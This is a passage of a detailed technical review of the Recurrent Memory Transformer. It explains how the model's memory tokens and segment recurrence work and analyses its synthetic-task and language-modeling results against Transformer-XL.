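# The Recurrent Memory Transformer of Bulatov, Kuratov and Burtsev (NeurIPS 2022)

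## How the Recurrent Memory Transformer works and how it differs from Transformer-XL

The Recurrent Memory Transformer (RMT) is a variant of the transformer, the neural network architecture behind most current language models. It reads texts longer than its input window by processing them one piece at a time and carrying a small set of vectors from each piece to the next. Bulatov, Kuratov and Burtsev introduced it in *Recurrent Memory Transformer*, which they posted in July 2022 and presented that year at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. All three belonged to the Neural Networks and Deep Learning Lab of the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, and Kuratov and Burtsev also worked at AIRI, an artificial intelligence research institute in Moscow.

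RMT cuts a text into segments and carries vectors called memory tokens from one segment to the next. Transformer-XL, a 2019 model and the paper's main point of comparison, already read text segment by segment. The memory tokens come from the Memory Transformer, which Burtsev and Kuratov built with two colleagues in 2020. In the talk abstract *Transformers with memory*, Burtsev (2025) presents RMT as the Memory Transformer with recurrence between segments added.

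### Self-attention and its cost

A transformer represents a text as a row of vectors, one for each token (a word or part of a word), and passes the row through a stack of layers. In each layer an operation called self-attention updates every vector with information from the others. The layer first computes a query, a key and a value from each vector. To update one position, it multiplies that position's query with the keys of the positions it may draw on, turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions. Rae and Razavi (2020), in *Do Transformers Need Deep Long-Range Memory?*, write the operation at position $t$ as

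$$\mathrm{attn}(h_t, h_{\le t}) = \sigma(q k^{\top})\,v$$

where $q$ comes from position $t$, $k$ and $v$ come from position $t$ and everything before it, and $\sigma$ is the softmax function that turns scores into weights. A real layer runs several of these operations side by side and combines the results.

The restriction to earlier positions is called the causal mask. Decoders such as GPT-2, which learn to predict the next word, need it because otherwise each position could copy the word it has to predict. Encoders such as BERT, which produce a representation of a finished text, have no such mask, so every position can attend to every other.

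In a text of $n$ tokens, attention takes up to $n$ comparisons to update one position, so updating all of them takes on the order of $n^2$. Doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the computation attention requires. Bulatov, Kuratov and Burtsev raise this problem, as do many earlier papers.

Bulatov, Kuratov and Burtsev's second criticism of the standard transformer is that it has no separate place to store information about the text as a whole. The vector at each position has to hold this information as well as describe its own word, so the global information ends up spread over many vectors. They call this "blurring" and argue that it makes global features harder to access. The blurring is a hypothesis, unlike the quadratic cost, which follows from arithmetic. They support it with pictures of attention patterns in small copying tasks but don't measure it directly.

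### The Transformer-XL cache

The simplest way to avoid the quadratic cost is to cut the text into segments and process each one alone. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Transformer-XL* that the model then cannot connect words in different segments and has to predict the first words of every segment with almost no context.

Their remedy is a cache. After processing a segment, Transformer-XL keeps the hidden states, meaning the vectors that each layer produced. When it processes the next segment, each layer can attend to the stored states as well as to the new ones. In the notation of the RMT paper, the input to layer $n$ for segment $\tau$ is

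$$\tilde{H}_{\tau}^{n-1} = [\,\mathrm{SG}(M_{-m:}^{n-1}) \circ H_{\tau}^{n-1}\,]$$

Here $H_{\tau}^{n-1}$ is the output of layer $n-1$ for the current segment, $M_{-m:}^{n-1}$ is the last $m$ states in that layer's cache, and $\circ$ concatenates the two sequences. Layer $n$ computes keys and values from the combined sequence but queries only from the current segment, so it uses the cached states without updating them.

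Reusing states from earlier segments makes word order ambiguous if each segment numbers its tokens from 0. In a blog post on Transformer-XL, Yang and Le (2019) give the example of two four-token segments, whose positions would run 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, 1, 2, 3. Transformer-XL avoids this ambiguity by encoding the distance between two tokens instead of their absolute positions.

SG stands for stop-gradient. Training a neural network involves sending an error signal backward through the computation to find out how each parameter contributed to the error. The stop-gradient blocks that signal at the border between segments, so training treats the cached states as constants. This limits the computation that training requires, but it also means that training never uses an error in one segment to correct what the model stored in the previous one. The model forms the cached states to predict words in their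 own segment, and their usefulness to the next segment is a by-product.

The number of layers limits how far back information can come from through the cache. In a 16-layer model, layer 16 of the current segment reads states that layer 15 produced for the previous segment. Those states drew on layer 14 of the segment before that, and so on. Each additional segment back requires another layer, so a model with $N$ layers reaches about $N$ segments back, and Dai and colleagues give the longest possible dependency as $O(N \times L)$ for segments of length $L$. For the 16-layer model, with segments and cache both 150 tokens long, that is roughly 2,400 tokens. A word much further back cannot influence the current prediction.

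The cache also takes a lot of room. Rae and Razavi calculated that the 24-layer Transformer-XL that Dai and colleagues ran on Wikipedia text, with 3,800 cached positions per layer, held 356 megabytes of state, while the average article in that text is 8 kilobytes. When they kept the long cache in only four layers and gave the other twenty a cache of 128 positions, the error in predicting the next character rose from 0.9846 to 0.9916 bits per character. Much of the stored state was evidently redundant, at least for that benchmark, so a far smaller memory already looked feasible two years before RMT.

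### Memory tokens and the causal mask

Burtsev, Peganov and colleagues (2020), in *Memory Transformer*, went after the blurring. They put $m$ extra vectors in front of the $n$ vectors of the text:

$$X^{mem+seq} = [X^{mem}; X^{seq}] \in \mathbb{R}^{(n+m)\times d}$$

where $d$ is the length of each vector. The extra vectors stand for no word. Training sets their starting values, and the layers then process them exactly like any other position, which leaves the model free to use them as storage.

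On German-to-English translation, adding 20 memory tokens raised a six-layer model's BLEU score (overlap with human translations, where higher is better) from 24.65 to 25.58. When Burtsev and colleagues removed the tokens from the trained model, its score fell to 3.87. The model had clearly come to depend on them, although the drop alone does not show what they held. Sapunov, a co-author of the 2020 paper, has since reported a stronger dependence in *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026). He trained a transformer that applies a single layer block repeatedly to very hard Sudoku puzzles. It solved 2.5% of them without memory tokens and 57.4% with eight. Other architectures solve such puzzles without memory tokens, as Sapunov notes, so the dependence is specific to that model.

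The translation model put its memory tokens in an encoder, where every position can attend to every other. In a decoder, the causal mask stops each position from attending to later ones. Within a single pass, memory tokens at the start therefore cannot attend to any of the words, and their contents are the same whatever the text is. Memory tokens at the end can attend to every word, but no word can attend to them.

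### One step of RMT

Bulatov and his co-authors put memory tokens in both places and let the passage from one segment to the next connect them. Let $X_{\tau}$ be the token vectors of segment $\tau$ before the first layer, and let $Z_{\tau}$ be the $m$ memory vectors that arrive from the segment before. For the first segment, these are trained starting values. RMT places one copy of the memory in front of the segment and an identical copy behind it, then runs the whole row through all $N$ layers:

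$$\mathrm{Transformer}(Z_{\tau} \circ X_{\tau} \circ Z_{\tau}) = Z_{\tau}^{read} \circ Y_{\tau} \circ Z_{\tau}^{write}$$

The output has the same three parts as the input, with $Y_{\tau}$ holding the results for the words. The front copy of the memory is the read memory, which gives the words access to earlier segments, and the rear copy is the write memory, which collects what the model will pass on.

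The attention mask gives the two copies of the memory different roles. Positions in the read memory attend only to one another. A word attends to the read memory, to the words before it in the segment and to itself. Positions in the write memory attend to the read memory, all the words and one another. The causal mask therefore still applies among the words, and no word receives information about later words through the memory.

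The output of the write memory then becomes the memory of the next segment, where RMT again places one copy in front of the words and one behind them:

$$Z_{\tau+1} = Z_{\tau}^{write}$$

Suppose the first segment of a story names a ship and the fourth mentions "the ship" again. While RMT processes the first segment, the write memory can attend to the name and store some information about it. The second and third segments do not mention the ship, so the write memory has to carry that information over from the old memory. In the fourth segment, the words can attend to the read memory and recover the name. The model is not programmed to do any of this and has to learn it in training.

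RMT leaves the transformer's layers unchanged and alters only what goes into the model and what happens to its output. Bulatov, Kuratov and Burtsev built their version on the Transformer-XL code, but the same method works with other transformers, including pretrained ones. *Scaling Transformer to 1M tokens and beyond with RMT* (Bulatov, Kuratov and colleagues, 2023) later applied it to BERT with a single copy of the memory at the front, which can both collect and supply information because an encoder has no causal mask.

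### Training through earlier segments

Whether the write memory stores anything useful becomes apparent only in later segments. To train it, the error signal has to travel back across the border that Transformer-XL closes. The standard method is backpropagation through time (BPTT), which treats the successive steps of a recurrent model as one deep network. Elsayed, Pham and Mahmood (2026), in *Streaming Recurrent Memory*, give the rule behind it. If $h_t$ is the state after step $t$ and $W$ is one of the model's parameter matrices, then

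$$\frac{\mathrm{d}h_t}{\mathrm{d}W} = \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial W} + \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}}\,\frac{\mathrm{d}h_{t-1}}{\mathrm{d}W}$$

The first term is the direct effect of $W$ during step $t$. The second is its effect through the previous state, which also depends on $W$ both directly and through the state before it, and so on back to the start. In RMT, a step is a segment and the state is the memory.

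Evaluating this expression requires the intermediate results of every step, so memory use and computation grow in proportion to the number of steps. Backpropagation is therefore usually stopped after a fixed number. "BPTT-3" means the signal flows back through three earlier segments. With 150-token segments and 10 memory tokens, the graphics processor (GPU) must hold the results of all layers for four segments of 170 positions each, compared with only one segment when training without BPTT.

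Stopping backpropagation early removes all training signal from further away, which Elsayed and colleagues warn can make learning short-sighted. It does not limit how far information can travel, because a model that has learned to preserve its memory over a few segments may keep doing so over many more. The 2023 follow-up found this on synthetic tasks after training on at most seven segments.

In the original experiments, the error signal passed back through zero to four earlier segments. At zero, the memory still passes forward, but the write memory receives no error signal, because no word in its own segment can attend to it. Anything useful it stores is then a side effect of parameters trained for other purposes. Going further back improved the language modeling results considerably but used a great deal of GPU memory, and the authors report unstable training and out-of-memory failures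 when they combined larger memories with more segments. They mention gradient checkpointing as one way to ease the problem. It saves GPU memory but takes more time, because it recomputes intermediate results when needed.

### A worked comparison

The paper's word-level language models have 16 layers and read segments of 150 tokens. In that setting, an RMT with 10 memory tokens passes 10 vectors from one segment to the next, while a Transformer-XL with a cache of 150 passes 150 per layer, or 2,400 in total. "Memory size" means the number of memory tokens in RMT but the number of cached positions per layer in Transformer-XL, so at an equal memory size of 10, the Transformer-XL still stores 160 vectors.

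The compute needed for attention depends on how many pairs of positions each layer compares. The table shows this number for a text of 1,500 tokens (ten segments), without accounting for masks.

| Model | Vectors passed on | Pairs compared per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer, one pass | none | 1,500 × 1,500 = 2,250,000 |
| Transformer-XL, cache of 150 | 2,400 | 10 × 150 × 300 = 450,000 |
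| RMT, 10 memory tokens | 10 | 10 × 170 × 170 = 289,000 |

Each RMT segment has 170 positions, made up of 150 text tokens and two copies of the memory. The single pass needs nearly eight times as many comparisons as RMT, and counting only the pairs that the masks allow barely changes this ratio. The gap widens with length, since doubling the text to 3,000 tokens doubles the number of comparisons for RMT but quadruples it for the single pass.

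RMT's advantage over Transformer-XL is more conditional. RMT computes queries for its memory positions and Transformer-XL does not, so RMT requires more attention computation at equal memory size. By this count, a Transformer-XL with a cache of 42 positions or fewer would require less computation than the RMT in the table. RMT saves attention computation only if its few memory tokens can perform as well as a considerably larger cache, which must be tested experimentally.

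Attention is also only part of the computation. Each layer has a feed-forward part that processes every position separately, and there RMT does about 13% more work than the single pass because it handles 1,700 positions instead of 1,500. In large models, the feed-forward part accounts for most of the computation until texts become very long. In the 2023 follow-up, Bulatov and colleagues estimated the total number of operations for an input of about two million tokens, split into segments of 512. By their estimate, RMT reduced the total by a factor of 29 for a model with 175 billion parameters and by up to 295 for a small one.

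The two models also differ in depth. In Transformer-XL, information from an old segment enters partway up the stack, and no path from an old word to a current prediction passes through more than 16 layers. RMT takes the memory from the top of the stack and feeds it in again at the bottom, so after $\tau$ segments the memory has passed through $\tau \times N$ layers, or 160 after ten segments with $N = 16$. The number of layers therefore doesn't limit how far back RMT can draw information, and the model can keep revising what it has stored. The drawbacks are that a stored fact can degrade over the longer chain of transformations and that the error signal has a longer path to travel in training.

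### What the design gives up

RMT processes the words within a segment in parallel, but it must process the segments in order because the bottom layer of each segment depends on the top-layer output of the previous one. A 16-layer model therefore computes 160 layers one after another to read ten segments, while a single pass over the same text takes 16. Transformer-XL also processes segments in order, but its constraint is looser because each layer depends only on the layer below from the previous segment. Modern hardware gets its speed from parallel work, so reducing the number of operations does not necessarily reduce the running time by the same proportion. *Diagonal Batching Unlocks Parallelism in Recurrent Memory Transformers for Long Contexts* (Sivtsov, Rodkin and colleagues, 2025) identifies this sequential execution as a performance bottleneck and presents a method intended to remove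 it.

RMT also sacrifices detail, because its memory never grows and the same ten vectors have to represent one earlier segment or a thousand. This fixed size means that, in use, RMT needs only one segment in GPU memory at a time, however long the text. But the model must select what to keep before it reaches the passage where it matters, and it can't recover anything it drops, whereas a transformer with full attention can go back to every earlier position. The authors acknowledged in 2023 that full attention might still do better given unlimited resources, and they suggested treating it as an upper bound on what RMT can achieve.

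## Controlled tests on copying, reversing, retrieval and equations

Ordinary text is a poor test of memory. Most words are fairly predictable from the few before them, so a model can score well while remembering almost nothing. Bulatov and colleagues therefore began with artificial tasks in which the answer depends on earlier segments. For example, a model may have to repeat a string of random symbols from several segments ago. Because the symbols follow no pattern, a transformer that processes each segment alone can only guess, and a model can succeed only by passing information between segments.

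### The four tasks

In the copy task, the model reads a random string and a special token that marks the start of generation, then writes the string twice. In the reverse task, it writes the string once, backwards. In associative retrieval, it reads four key-value pairs and then one of the keys, and must give the matching value. The strings in the table are shortened illustrations, while the equation is a sample from the paper.

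| Task | Input | Required output |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | k 3 f a | k 3 f a k 3 f a |
| Reverse | k 3 f a | a f 3 k |
| Associative retrieval | b7 m2 x5 r9, then m | 2 |
| Quadratic equation | −4x² + 392x − 2208 = 0 | a worked solution, then 6, 92 |

To make an equation, the authors drew two roots between −100 and 100, multiplied out $(x-x_1)(x-x_2)$ and scaled the coefficients by a random factor. A fifth of the equations have no real roots. The worked solution to the sample has four steps:

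$$x^2-98x+552=0$$
$$D=98^2-4\cdot1\cdot552=7396=86^2$$
$$x=(98-86)/2=6$$
$$x=(98+86)/2=92$$

The equation, the solution and the answer, in that order, make up six pieces, each padded to 30 characters. The model has to generate both the solution and the answer, but only the answer is scored, and it must be completely right.

The copy and reverse datasets with 24-symbol strings and the retrieval dataset each had 100,000 training, 5,000 validation and 10,000 test examples. The equations dataset had 100,000 training, 10,000 validation and 20,000 test examples. The models were small, with four layers for copying and reversing and six for the other two tasks. Training a model on the 24-symbol strings took between one hour and three days on a single consumer graphics card.

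Bulatov, Kuratov and Burtsev computed the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) only on the target, the part the model has to produce. The source string is random, so the model would learn nothing from predicting it.

### Copying and reversing

When the whole sequence fitted into one segment, the baseline, Transformer-XL and RMT all solved copy and reverse perfectly. With more segments, the baseline performed poorly, and the Memory Transformer did no better because its memory tokens carry nothing from one segment to the next. Transformer-XL's accuracy, the share of characters it got right, had fallen by up to 0.2 at six segments. At nine segments it was only about 0.2, close to the baseline and well below RMT.

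Both models had a memory size equal to the segment length in this comparison, which gave Transformer-XL more total storage. In the copy task, a 24-symbol source and its two copies make 72 tokens. When these are split into nine segments of eight tokens, the source fills the first three. RMT carried eight vectors from segment to segment and had to fit three symbols into each. The four-layer Transformer-XL cached eight positions per layer, or 32 vectors, which is more than one per symbol.

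Transformer-XL's cache, however, held only the latest segment. To produce the first symbols of the copy in segment four, the model needed information from segment one, which could reach it only through the states of segments two and three. Four layers are enough for that relay, but the stop-gradient prevents errors in segment four from training the model to store the information in earlier states, so the difficulty was probably in learning the relay. Reversing the same string in six segments would be harder, because the last segment would need symbols from five segments back, and four layers cannot reach that far.

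The difference persisted on longer strings. When a 360-token copy sequence was split into more and more segments, RMT continued to solve the task perfectly, while Transformer-XL eventually fell to the level of the baseline. In a second test, the segments stayed at 120 tokens and the memory size at 60 while the sequence was lengthened up to 1,080 tokens. Transformer-XL soon failed, and RMT began to degrade at 720. These lengths count the source and its two copies, so at 720 tokens the source has 240 symbols and each memory vector must hold four of them, compared with two at 360.

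### Retrieval and equations

RMT's advantage on copying evidently does not extend to associative retrieval, which requires picking one item from a short list. Up to four segments, RMT solved the task with Transformer-XL close behind. At five segments, RMT's accuracy fell slightly and Transformer-XL's average rose above it. Bulatov, Kuratov and Burtsev describe the two models as on par and give no reason for the change. The input is only ten tokens long, so each of the five segments holds about two tokens, and a six-layer Transformer-XL can reach all ten.

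Four pairs are also too few to show how much RMT can hold in memory. *GradMem* (Kuratov, Kairov and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that shares all three RMT authors, tested a harder version of the task with two-character keys and values. A four-layer RMT with eight memory vectors read all the pairs in one segment and answered in the next. It scored 100% with four and with eight pairs, but 45.5% with 16, 44.3% with 32, 19.3% with 64 and 12.9% with 96. A transformer with full attention scored above 96% at every number of pairs.

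Rodkin, Kuratov and colleagues (2024), in *Associative Recurrent Memory Transformer*, give a formula for turning such scores into a number of stored pairs. If a model knows $k$ of $n$ pairs and guesses the rest among $v$ possible values, its expected accuracy $\alpha$ implies

$$k = \frac{n(v\alpha - 1)}{v-1}$$

Each of the two characters has 62 possibilities, so $v$ is 3,844 and guessing barely affects the score. The formula gives about 7, 14, 12 and 12 stored pairs for the *GradMem* scores on inputs of 16 or more pairs. RMT's capacity in that setting was therefore around a dozen pairs, regardless of how many the input contained.

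How RMT wrote to its memory limited it here at least as much as the memory's size did. GradMem uses the same transformer and the same eight vectors, but fills the vectors by running gradient descent on them for each new text, to make the text reconstructible. It scored 96.3% on 16 pairs with one gradient step and 88.4% on 96 pairs with five, so the vectors could hold more than RMT stored in them. Letting RMT read the pairs twice raised its average on 16 pairs to 69.6%, but with a standard deviation of 28 points over three runs.

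On the equations, the baseline scored 0.99 with the whole sequence in one segment, which Bulatov and colleagues treat as the upper bound. With the sequence split into six segments and a memory size of 30, RMT also scored 0.99, while Transformer-XL scored 0.93. They list these two scores as 99.8% and 93.4% in the paper's code repository. They report no six-segment score for a model without memory, so it is less clear how much memory helps on this task than on copying.

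The equations also require less long-range memory than their length suggests. Each line of the sample solution can be worked out from the line before it, except the answer, which needs the first root from two segments back. Transformer-XL's cache directly covers only the preceding segment, so the model has to relay that root through the segment in between, which may account for some of its errors. The task tests whether a model can pass exact numbers along a short chain, rather than whether it can remember something over a long stretch of text.

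### What the attention maps add

The accuracy scores show that RMT carried information between segments. To find out how, Bulatov, Kuratov and Burtsev examined attention maps, which are grids where the darkness of each cell shows how much weight one position gives to another.

In models trained on copy and reverse, Bulatov, Kuratov and Burtsev found an attention pattern for writing to memory, in which successive positions of the write memory attend to successive words, forming a diagonal line. For the reverse task the line runs the other way, so the model stores the string backwards. When the model produces the target, the words attend to the read memory. Another pattern connects the read memory to the write memory and appears mostly when there are many segments. They interpret it as rewriting, which keeps old information available for longer.

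Bulatov, Kuratov and Burtsev also tested memories smaller than a segment. In a copy task with six segments, the attention maps show RMT compressing 12 tokens into six memory tokens and later reading them out. On reverse with four segments and a memory size of 6, RMT reached an accuracy of 1.0 and Transformer-XL 0.8. Transformer-XL's maps show it reading several symbols from one cached state, which the authors take as evidence that it has to mix old and new information in the same vectors. RMT also has to store several symbols per vector, since the source has 24 symbols and the memory has six vectors, but it doesn't have to use those vectors to represent the current segment's tokens as well.

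The score of 1.0 is causal evidence that the memory worked, because in the last segment the model must produce symbols from the first, and only the memory tokens carry information between them. The attention maps are weaker evidence for the more specific claim they are meant to support, that RMT stores symbols in order and retrieves them from where it stored them. They show which positions the model attends to, but not what information it gets from them or whether the output would change if it attended elsewhere.

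Two 2019 studies of language models show why attention maps are hard to interpret. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) found that very different attention patterns could often produce nearly the same prediction. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) found many cases in which the highest attention weights had little effect on a model's decision. Neither result transfers directly to RMT. Jain and Wallace found that attention agreed least with importance in recurrent encoders, which blend neighboring words before attention is applied, and agreed better in other encoders. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) also describes a reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*, which found that the substituted patterns performed less reliably than the learned ones. The diagonals in RMT's maps are easier to interpret than attention over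 a film review because they come from tasks whose solution is known. However, Bulatov, Kuratov and Burtsev selected the maps they printed and do not report how often each pattern occurs.

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews this debate and argues for changing a component and observing the result. Burtsev and colleagues had done something similar with the Memory Transformer. When they removed the memory tokens from a model trained with 10, its BLEU score for translation fell from 25.07 to 11.75, but it fell further, to 7.87, when they instead added 20 extra tokens. Part of the damage may therefore come from giving the model an input it has never seen, whatever the tokens contain. Exchanging a single memory vector between two strings would avoid most of this problem, but the RMT paper does not include such an experiment. If RMT stores symbols in order,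 the exchange should change only the corresponding symbols in the output.

### How RMT learned to write

According to the caption of the main figure for the short copy, reverse and retrieval tasks, RMT passed no gradients between segments in that experiment, so the write memory received no error signal.

The rule about the loss makes this even stranger, because a segment that contains only source symbols has no loss and, without gradients from later segments, contributes nothing to training. In a copy task with nine segments, this applies to the first three, where the model has to store the string. Even the starting values of the memory tokens would not be trained, because only the first segment uses them.

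The most likely explanation is that RMT learned to write to memory as a side effect of learning to read from it. The same layers process the words and the memory tokens. In target segments, training teaches these layers to find a symbol and reproduce it, and the write memory may then do something similar with the words that precede it. The model would only have to learn to decode the result. This is plausible for copying, because storing and reproducing follow the same order. It fits reversing less well. If the model stores the string backwards, it has to read it forwards, but applying the same operation at both stages would reverse the string twice and restore the original order.

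The captions of the reverse maps give the segment and memory sizes but not the BPTT setting, so these maps may come from other training runs in which gradients did flow. The caption of the main figure could also be wrong. Bulatov and colleagues do not discuss this or compare training with and without gradients on these tasks. Their repository includes the raw results, and the models can be retrained on modest hardware, so someone could settle the question.

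The result is unexpected given another paper from the same month. In *Explain My Surprise*, Sorokin, Buzun and colleagues (2022), including Burtsev, trained recurrent networks to repeat ten symbols after delays of 110 to 5,010 steps. Networks trained with backpropagation over short stretches did much worse than those trained with the paper's own method, MemUP, which picks out hard-to-predict later events and sends the error from them directly to the memory. RMT, as the caption describes it, had no such connection, but its delays were far shorter and each step covered a whole segment.

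### Limits of the design

The four tasks show that a small RMT can learn to carry exact information across several segments, often where Transformer-XL cannot. They provide little evidence about whether it can select what to carry. In copying and reversing, every symbol matters equally and its use is fixed from the start, whereas a reader of ordinary text has to discard most details without knowing which ones will matter later. Random strings also can't be summarized, so these tests measure exact storage rather than the ability to summarize.

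Bulatov, Kuratov and Burtsev trained a separate model for each task, so each could specialize in one way of writing to memory. A model that stores strings backwards because it only has to reverse them hasn't learned a general-purpose memory. The tasks also don't require replacing an outdated fact. Rodkin and colleagues later tested this by repeating keys with new values and asking for the latest one. RMT could do it, with a slight loss of accuracy once the number of updates exceeded what it had seen in training.

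In the main comparison and in the equation task, the memory was as large as a segment. With one memory vector per token, RMT could copy a whole segment into memory before it had to compress anything. The experiments with half-sized memories were more demanding, but they still provided one vector for every two tokens of a segment. The language models trained on Wikipedia text had far less memory relative to segment length, for example 10 memory tokens for a segment of 150.

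## Tests on language modeling and news classification

In language modeling, a model learns to predict each word of a text from the words before it. This training doesn't specify which information will help with later predictions, so an RMT has to learn that too.

### The benchmarks and the models

Bulatov and colleagues used two benchmarks from English Wikipedia. WikiText-103 has 103 million words of running text and a vocabulary of 267,735 words. Ding, Shang and colleagues (2020) report in *ERNIE-Doc* that the 28,000 articles in WikiText-103 average about 3,600 tokens, or 24 segments of 150. Enwik8 is the first 100 million bytes of a Wikipedia dump, including markup, and the model predicts it one character at a time.

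The usual score for word-level prediction is perplexity. If $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next, then over a text of $T$ words

$$\mathrm{ppl} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 24 means the model is about as uncertain as if it had to pick from 24 equally likely words. Bits per character is the average negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model assigns to each correct character, so a score of 1 corresponds to a choice between two equally likely characters. Lower scores are better on both measures.

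The WikiText-103 models had 16 layers and trained for 200,000 steps, and the enwik8 models had 12 layers and trained for 400,000. Most runs took 10 to 30 hours on two data-center GPUs. Transformer-XL has 151 million parameters with 16 layers and 41 million with 12, and RMT adds only a few vectors.

These models were small even for 2022, the year all the RMT scores below come from. Dai and colleagues had reached a perplexity of 18.3 in 2019 with a larger Transformer-XL, and *GNN-LM* (2021) had lowered the WikiText-103 record to 14.8. The RMT results are therefore useful for comparing ways of carrying information between segments at a fixed model size, but are of little use for judging how good a language model could be.

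To check their setup, Bulatov, Kuratov and Burtsev retrained Transformer-XL. Their model reached a perplexity of 24.12, compared with the published 24.0, and 1.071 bits per character, compared with 1.06. The scores are close, but the test conditions may have differed. Their tables list the published models with caches of 150 and 512, whereas *Memory-efficient Stochastic methods for Memory-based Transformers* (2023) lists the same scores with contexts of 640 and 3,800. The smaller numbers are probably the cache sizes used in training. Ding and colleagues, who copied Transformer-XL's settings, trained with a cache of 150 and tested with 640.

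### Results on WikiText-103

Bulatov, Kuratov and Burtsev ran the models with segments of 150 words and of 50 words. Shorter segments make the task harder for RMT, because the same few vectors have to carry information across three times as many segment boundaries. The table shows selected results, with the best BPTT setting for each RMT.

| Segment length | Model | Memory size | Vectors passed on | Perplexity |
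|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | Baseline | 0 | 0 | 29.95 |
| 150 | Memory Transformer | 10 | 0 | 29.63 |
| 150 | RMT | 10 | 10 | 25.04 |
| 150 | RMT | 25 | 25 | 24.85 |
| 150 | Transformer-XL | 25 | 400 | 25.57 |
| 150 | Transformer-XL | 75 | 1,200 | 24.68 |
| 150 | Transformer-XL | 150 | 2,400 | 24.12 |
| 50 | Baseline | 0 | 0 | 39.05 |
| 50 | RMT | 1 | 1 | 28.40 |
| 50 | RMT | 5 | 5 | 26.67 |
| 50 | RMT | 10 | 10 | 26.25 |
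| 50 | Transformer-XL | 10 | 160 | 28.98 |
| 50 | Transformer-XL | 50 | 800 | 26.54 |
| 50 | Transformer-XL | 200 | 3,200 | 25.14 |

The Memory Transformer, which has memory tokens but no link between segments, barely improves on the baseline. RMT's gain therefore comes from that link and not from the extra tokens.

The paper concludes that RMT can match Transformer-XL with "up to 10 times smaller memory". This refers to the results at segment length 50, where RMT with one memory token does slightly better than Transformer-XL with a cache of 10, and RMT with five tokens comes close to Transformer-XL with a cache of 50. At segment length 150, the ratio falls to three, as RMT needs 25 tokens to come close to a cache of 75.

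Transformer-XL with a large cache still gives the best predictions. At segment length 50, the best RMT in the paper has 50 memory tokens and a perplexity of 26.03, which is worse than Transformer-XL with a cache of 100 (25.66) or 200. At segment length 150, no RMT matches the 24.12 of Transformer-XL with a full cache.

Most of the benefit probably comes from text just before the segment boundary. With segments of length 50, caching even a single position in Transformer-XL lowers perplexity from 39.05 to 32.35.

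### Results on enwik8

The character-level results follow the same pattern. With segments of 128 characters, RMT with five memory tokens scored 1.231 bits per character, and Transformer-XL scored 1.230 with a cache of 40, eight times as large. Transformer-XL improved to 1.196 with a cache of 75 and to 1.140 with a cache of 200, while the best RMT, with 20 memory tokens, reached only 1.222.

Bulatov, Kuratov and Burtsev give no enwik8 score for a model without memory, so the size of RMT's gain over that baseline is unknown. They also report no RMT score for segments of 512 characters, the length at which their Transformer-XL scored 1.071.

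### What a smaller memory saves

The difference in storage is larger than a factor of ten. A cache of 50 holds 50 vectors at each of 16 layers, or 800 in total, which is 160 times as many as five memory tokens. Each vector has 410 numbers, so at four bytes per number, the cache takes about 1.3 megabytes for each text and the memory tokens take about 8 kilobytes.

Bulatov, Kuratov and Burtsev note that the smaller memory reduces the GPU memory needed to run the model. The reduction hardly matters at this scale, since the parameters alone take about 600 megabytes, but it would matter more for a larger model with a long cache or for a server processing many texts at once.

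Whether RMT needs less attention computation than Transformer-XL to reach a similar perplexity depends on the segment length. At length 150, an RMT with 10 memory tokens compares as many pairs of positions as a Transformer-XL with a cache of about 42. Its perplexity of 25.04 is between those for caches of 25 and 75, roughly what a cache of 42 would be expected to give, so RMT saves no computation. At length 50, an RMT with 5 memory tokens compares as many pairs as a Transformer-XL with a cache of 22 but performs almost as well as one with a cache of 50.

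Even that advantage disappears when the feed-forward part of each layer is included. In these models, that part takes about 1.7 million multiplications per position (2 × 410 × 2,100), while attending to 100 positions takes about 0.1 million. An RMT with five memory tokens sends 60 positions through each layer for every 50 words, and the feed-forward work on the 10 extra positions exceeds what it saves on attention.

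### The effect of BPTT depth and memory size

RMT's results against Transformer-XL depend on letting the error signal flow back through earlier segments. The table gives perplexity at segment length 50 by the number of segments the signal crossed. A dash marks a combination with no reported score.

| Memory tokens | BPTT-0 | BPTT-1 | BPTT-2 | BPTT-3 | BPTT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.33 | 28.71 | 28.44 | 28.40 | – |
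| 5 | 30.32 | 27.05 | 26.83 | 26.75 | 26.67 |
| 10 | 30.69 | 27.95 | 26.62 | 26.37 | 26.25 |
| 25 | 29.75 | 26.32 | 27.31 | – | – |
| 50 | 29.75 | 26.03 | – | – | – |

With 10 memory tokens, RMT's perplexity falls from 30.69 without BPTT to 26.37 with BPTT through three segments. Without BPTT, no RMT in the table matches a Transformer-XL with a cache of 10 (28.98), so the claim of a tenfold smaller memory would not hold. On enwik8, RMT with 20 memory tokens also does worse without BPTT (1.301) than Transformer-XL with a cache of 10 (1.283), but it scores 1.229 with BPTT through one segment.

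As in the copying tasks, a write memory that receives no error signal is still far better than no memory. Every perplexity in the BPTT-0 column is well below the baseline's 39.05.

Most of the improvement from BPTT comes with the first segment. With five memory tokens, extending BPTT from zero to one previous segment lowers perplexity by 3.27, and adding the next three lowers it by a further 0.38 in total. This fits the view that, on this benchmark, the useful information from earlier segments is mainly in the adjacent one.

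Transformer-XL's stop-gradient keeps the error signal from crossing the border between segments, so the comparison changes both the form of the memory and the way the model learns to fill it. Training Transformer-XL without the stop-gradient would separate the effects of these two changes, but the paper includes no such run.

Bulatov and colleagues report out-of-memory failures with deeper BPTT, which probably explain some of the dashes. The instability they also report is visible in the scores. With 25 tokens, perplexity got worse when the signal crossed two segments instead of one. With 10 tokens and BPTT-1, the standard deviation between runs was 1.32, larger than many of the differences under discussion, but it fell to 0.01 with BPTT-3.

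Extra memory tokens also helped less and less. At BPTT-1, going from one token to five lowered perplexity by 1.66, and going from five to 50 lowered it by only 1.02. Enlarging Transformer-XL's cache from five to 50 lowered its perplexity by 3.52. Bulatov, Kuratov and Burtsev suggest that RMT has an optimal memory size for a given task. But Transformer-XL kept improving up to a cache of 200, so the earlier text still held useful information that RMT failed to use. The GradMem retrieval results likewise suggest that learning to write to memory is the bottleneck.

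### The combined model

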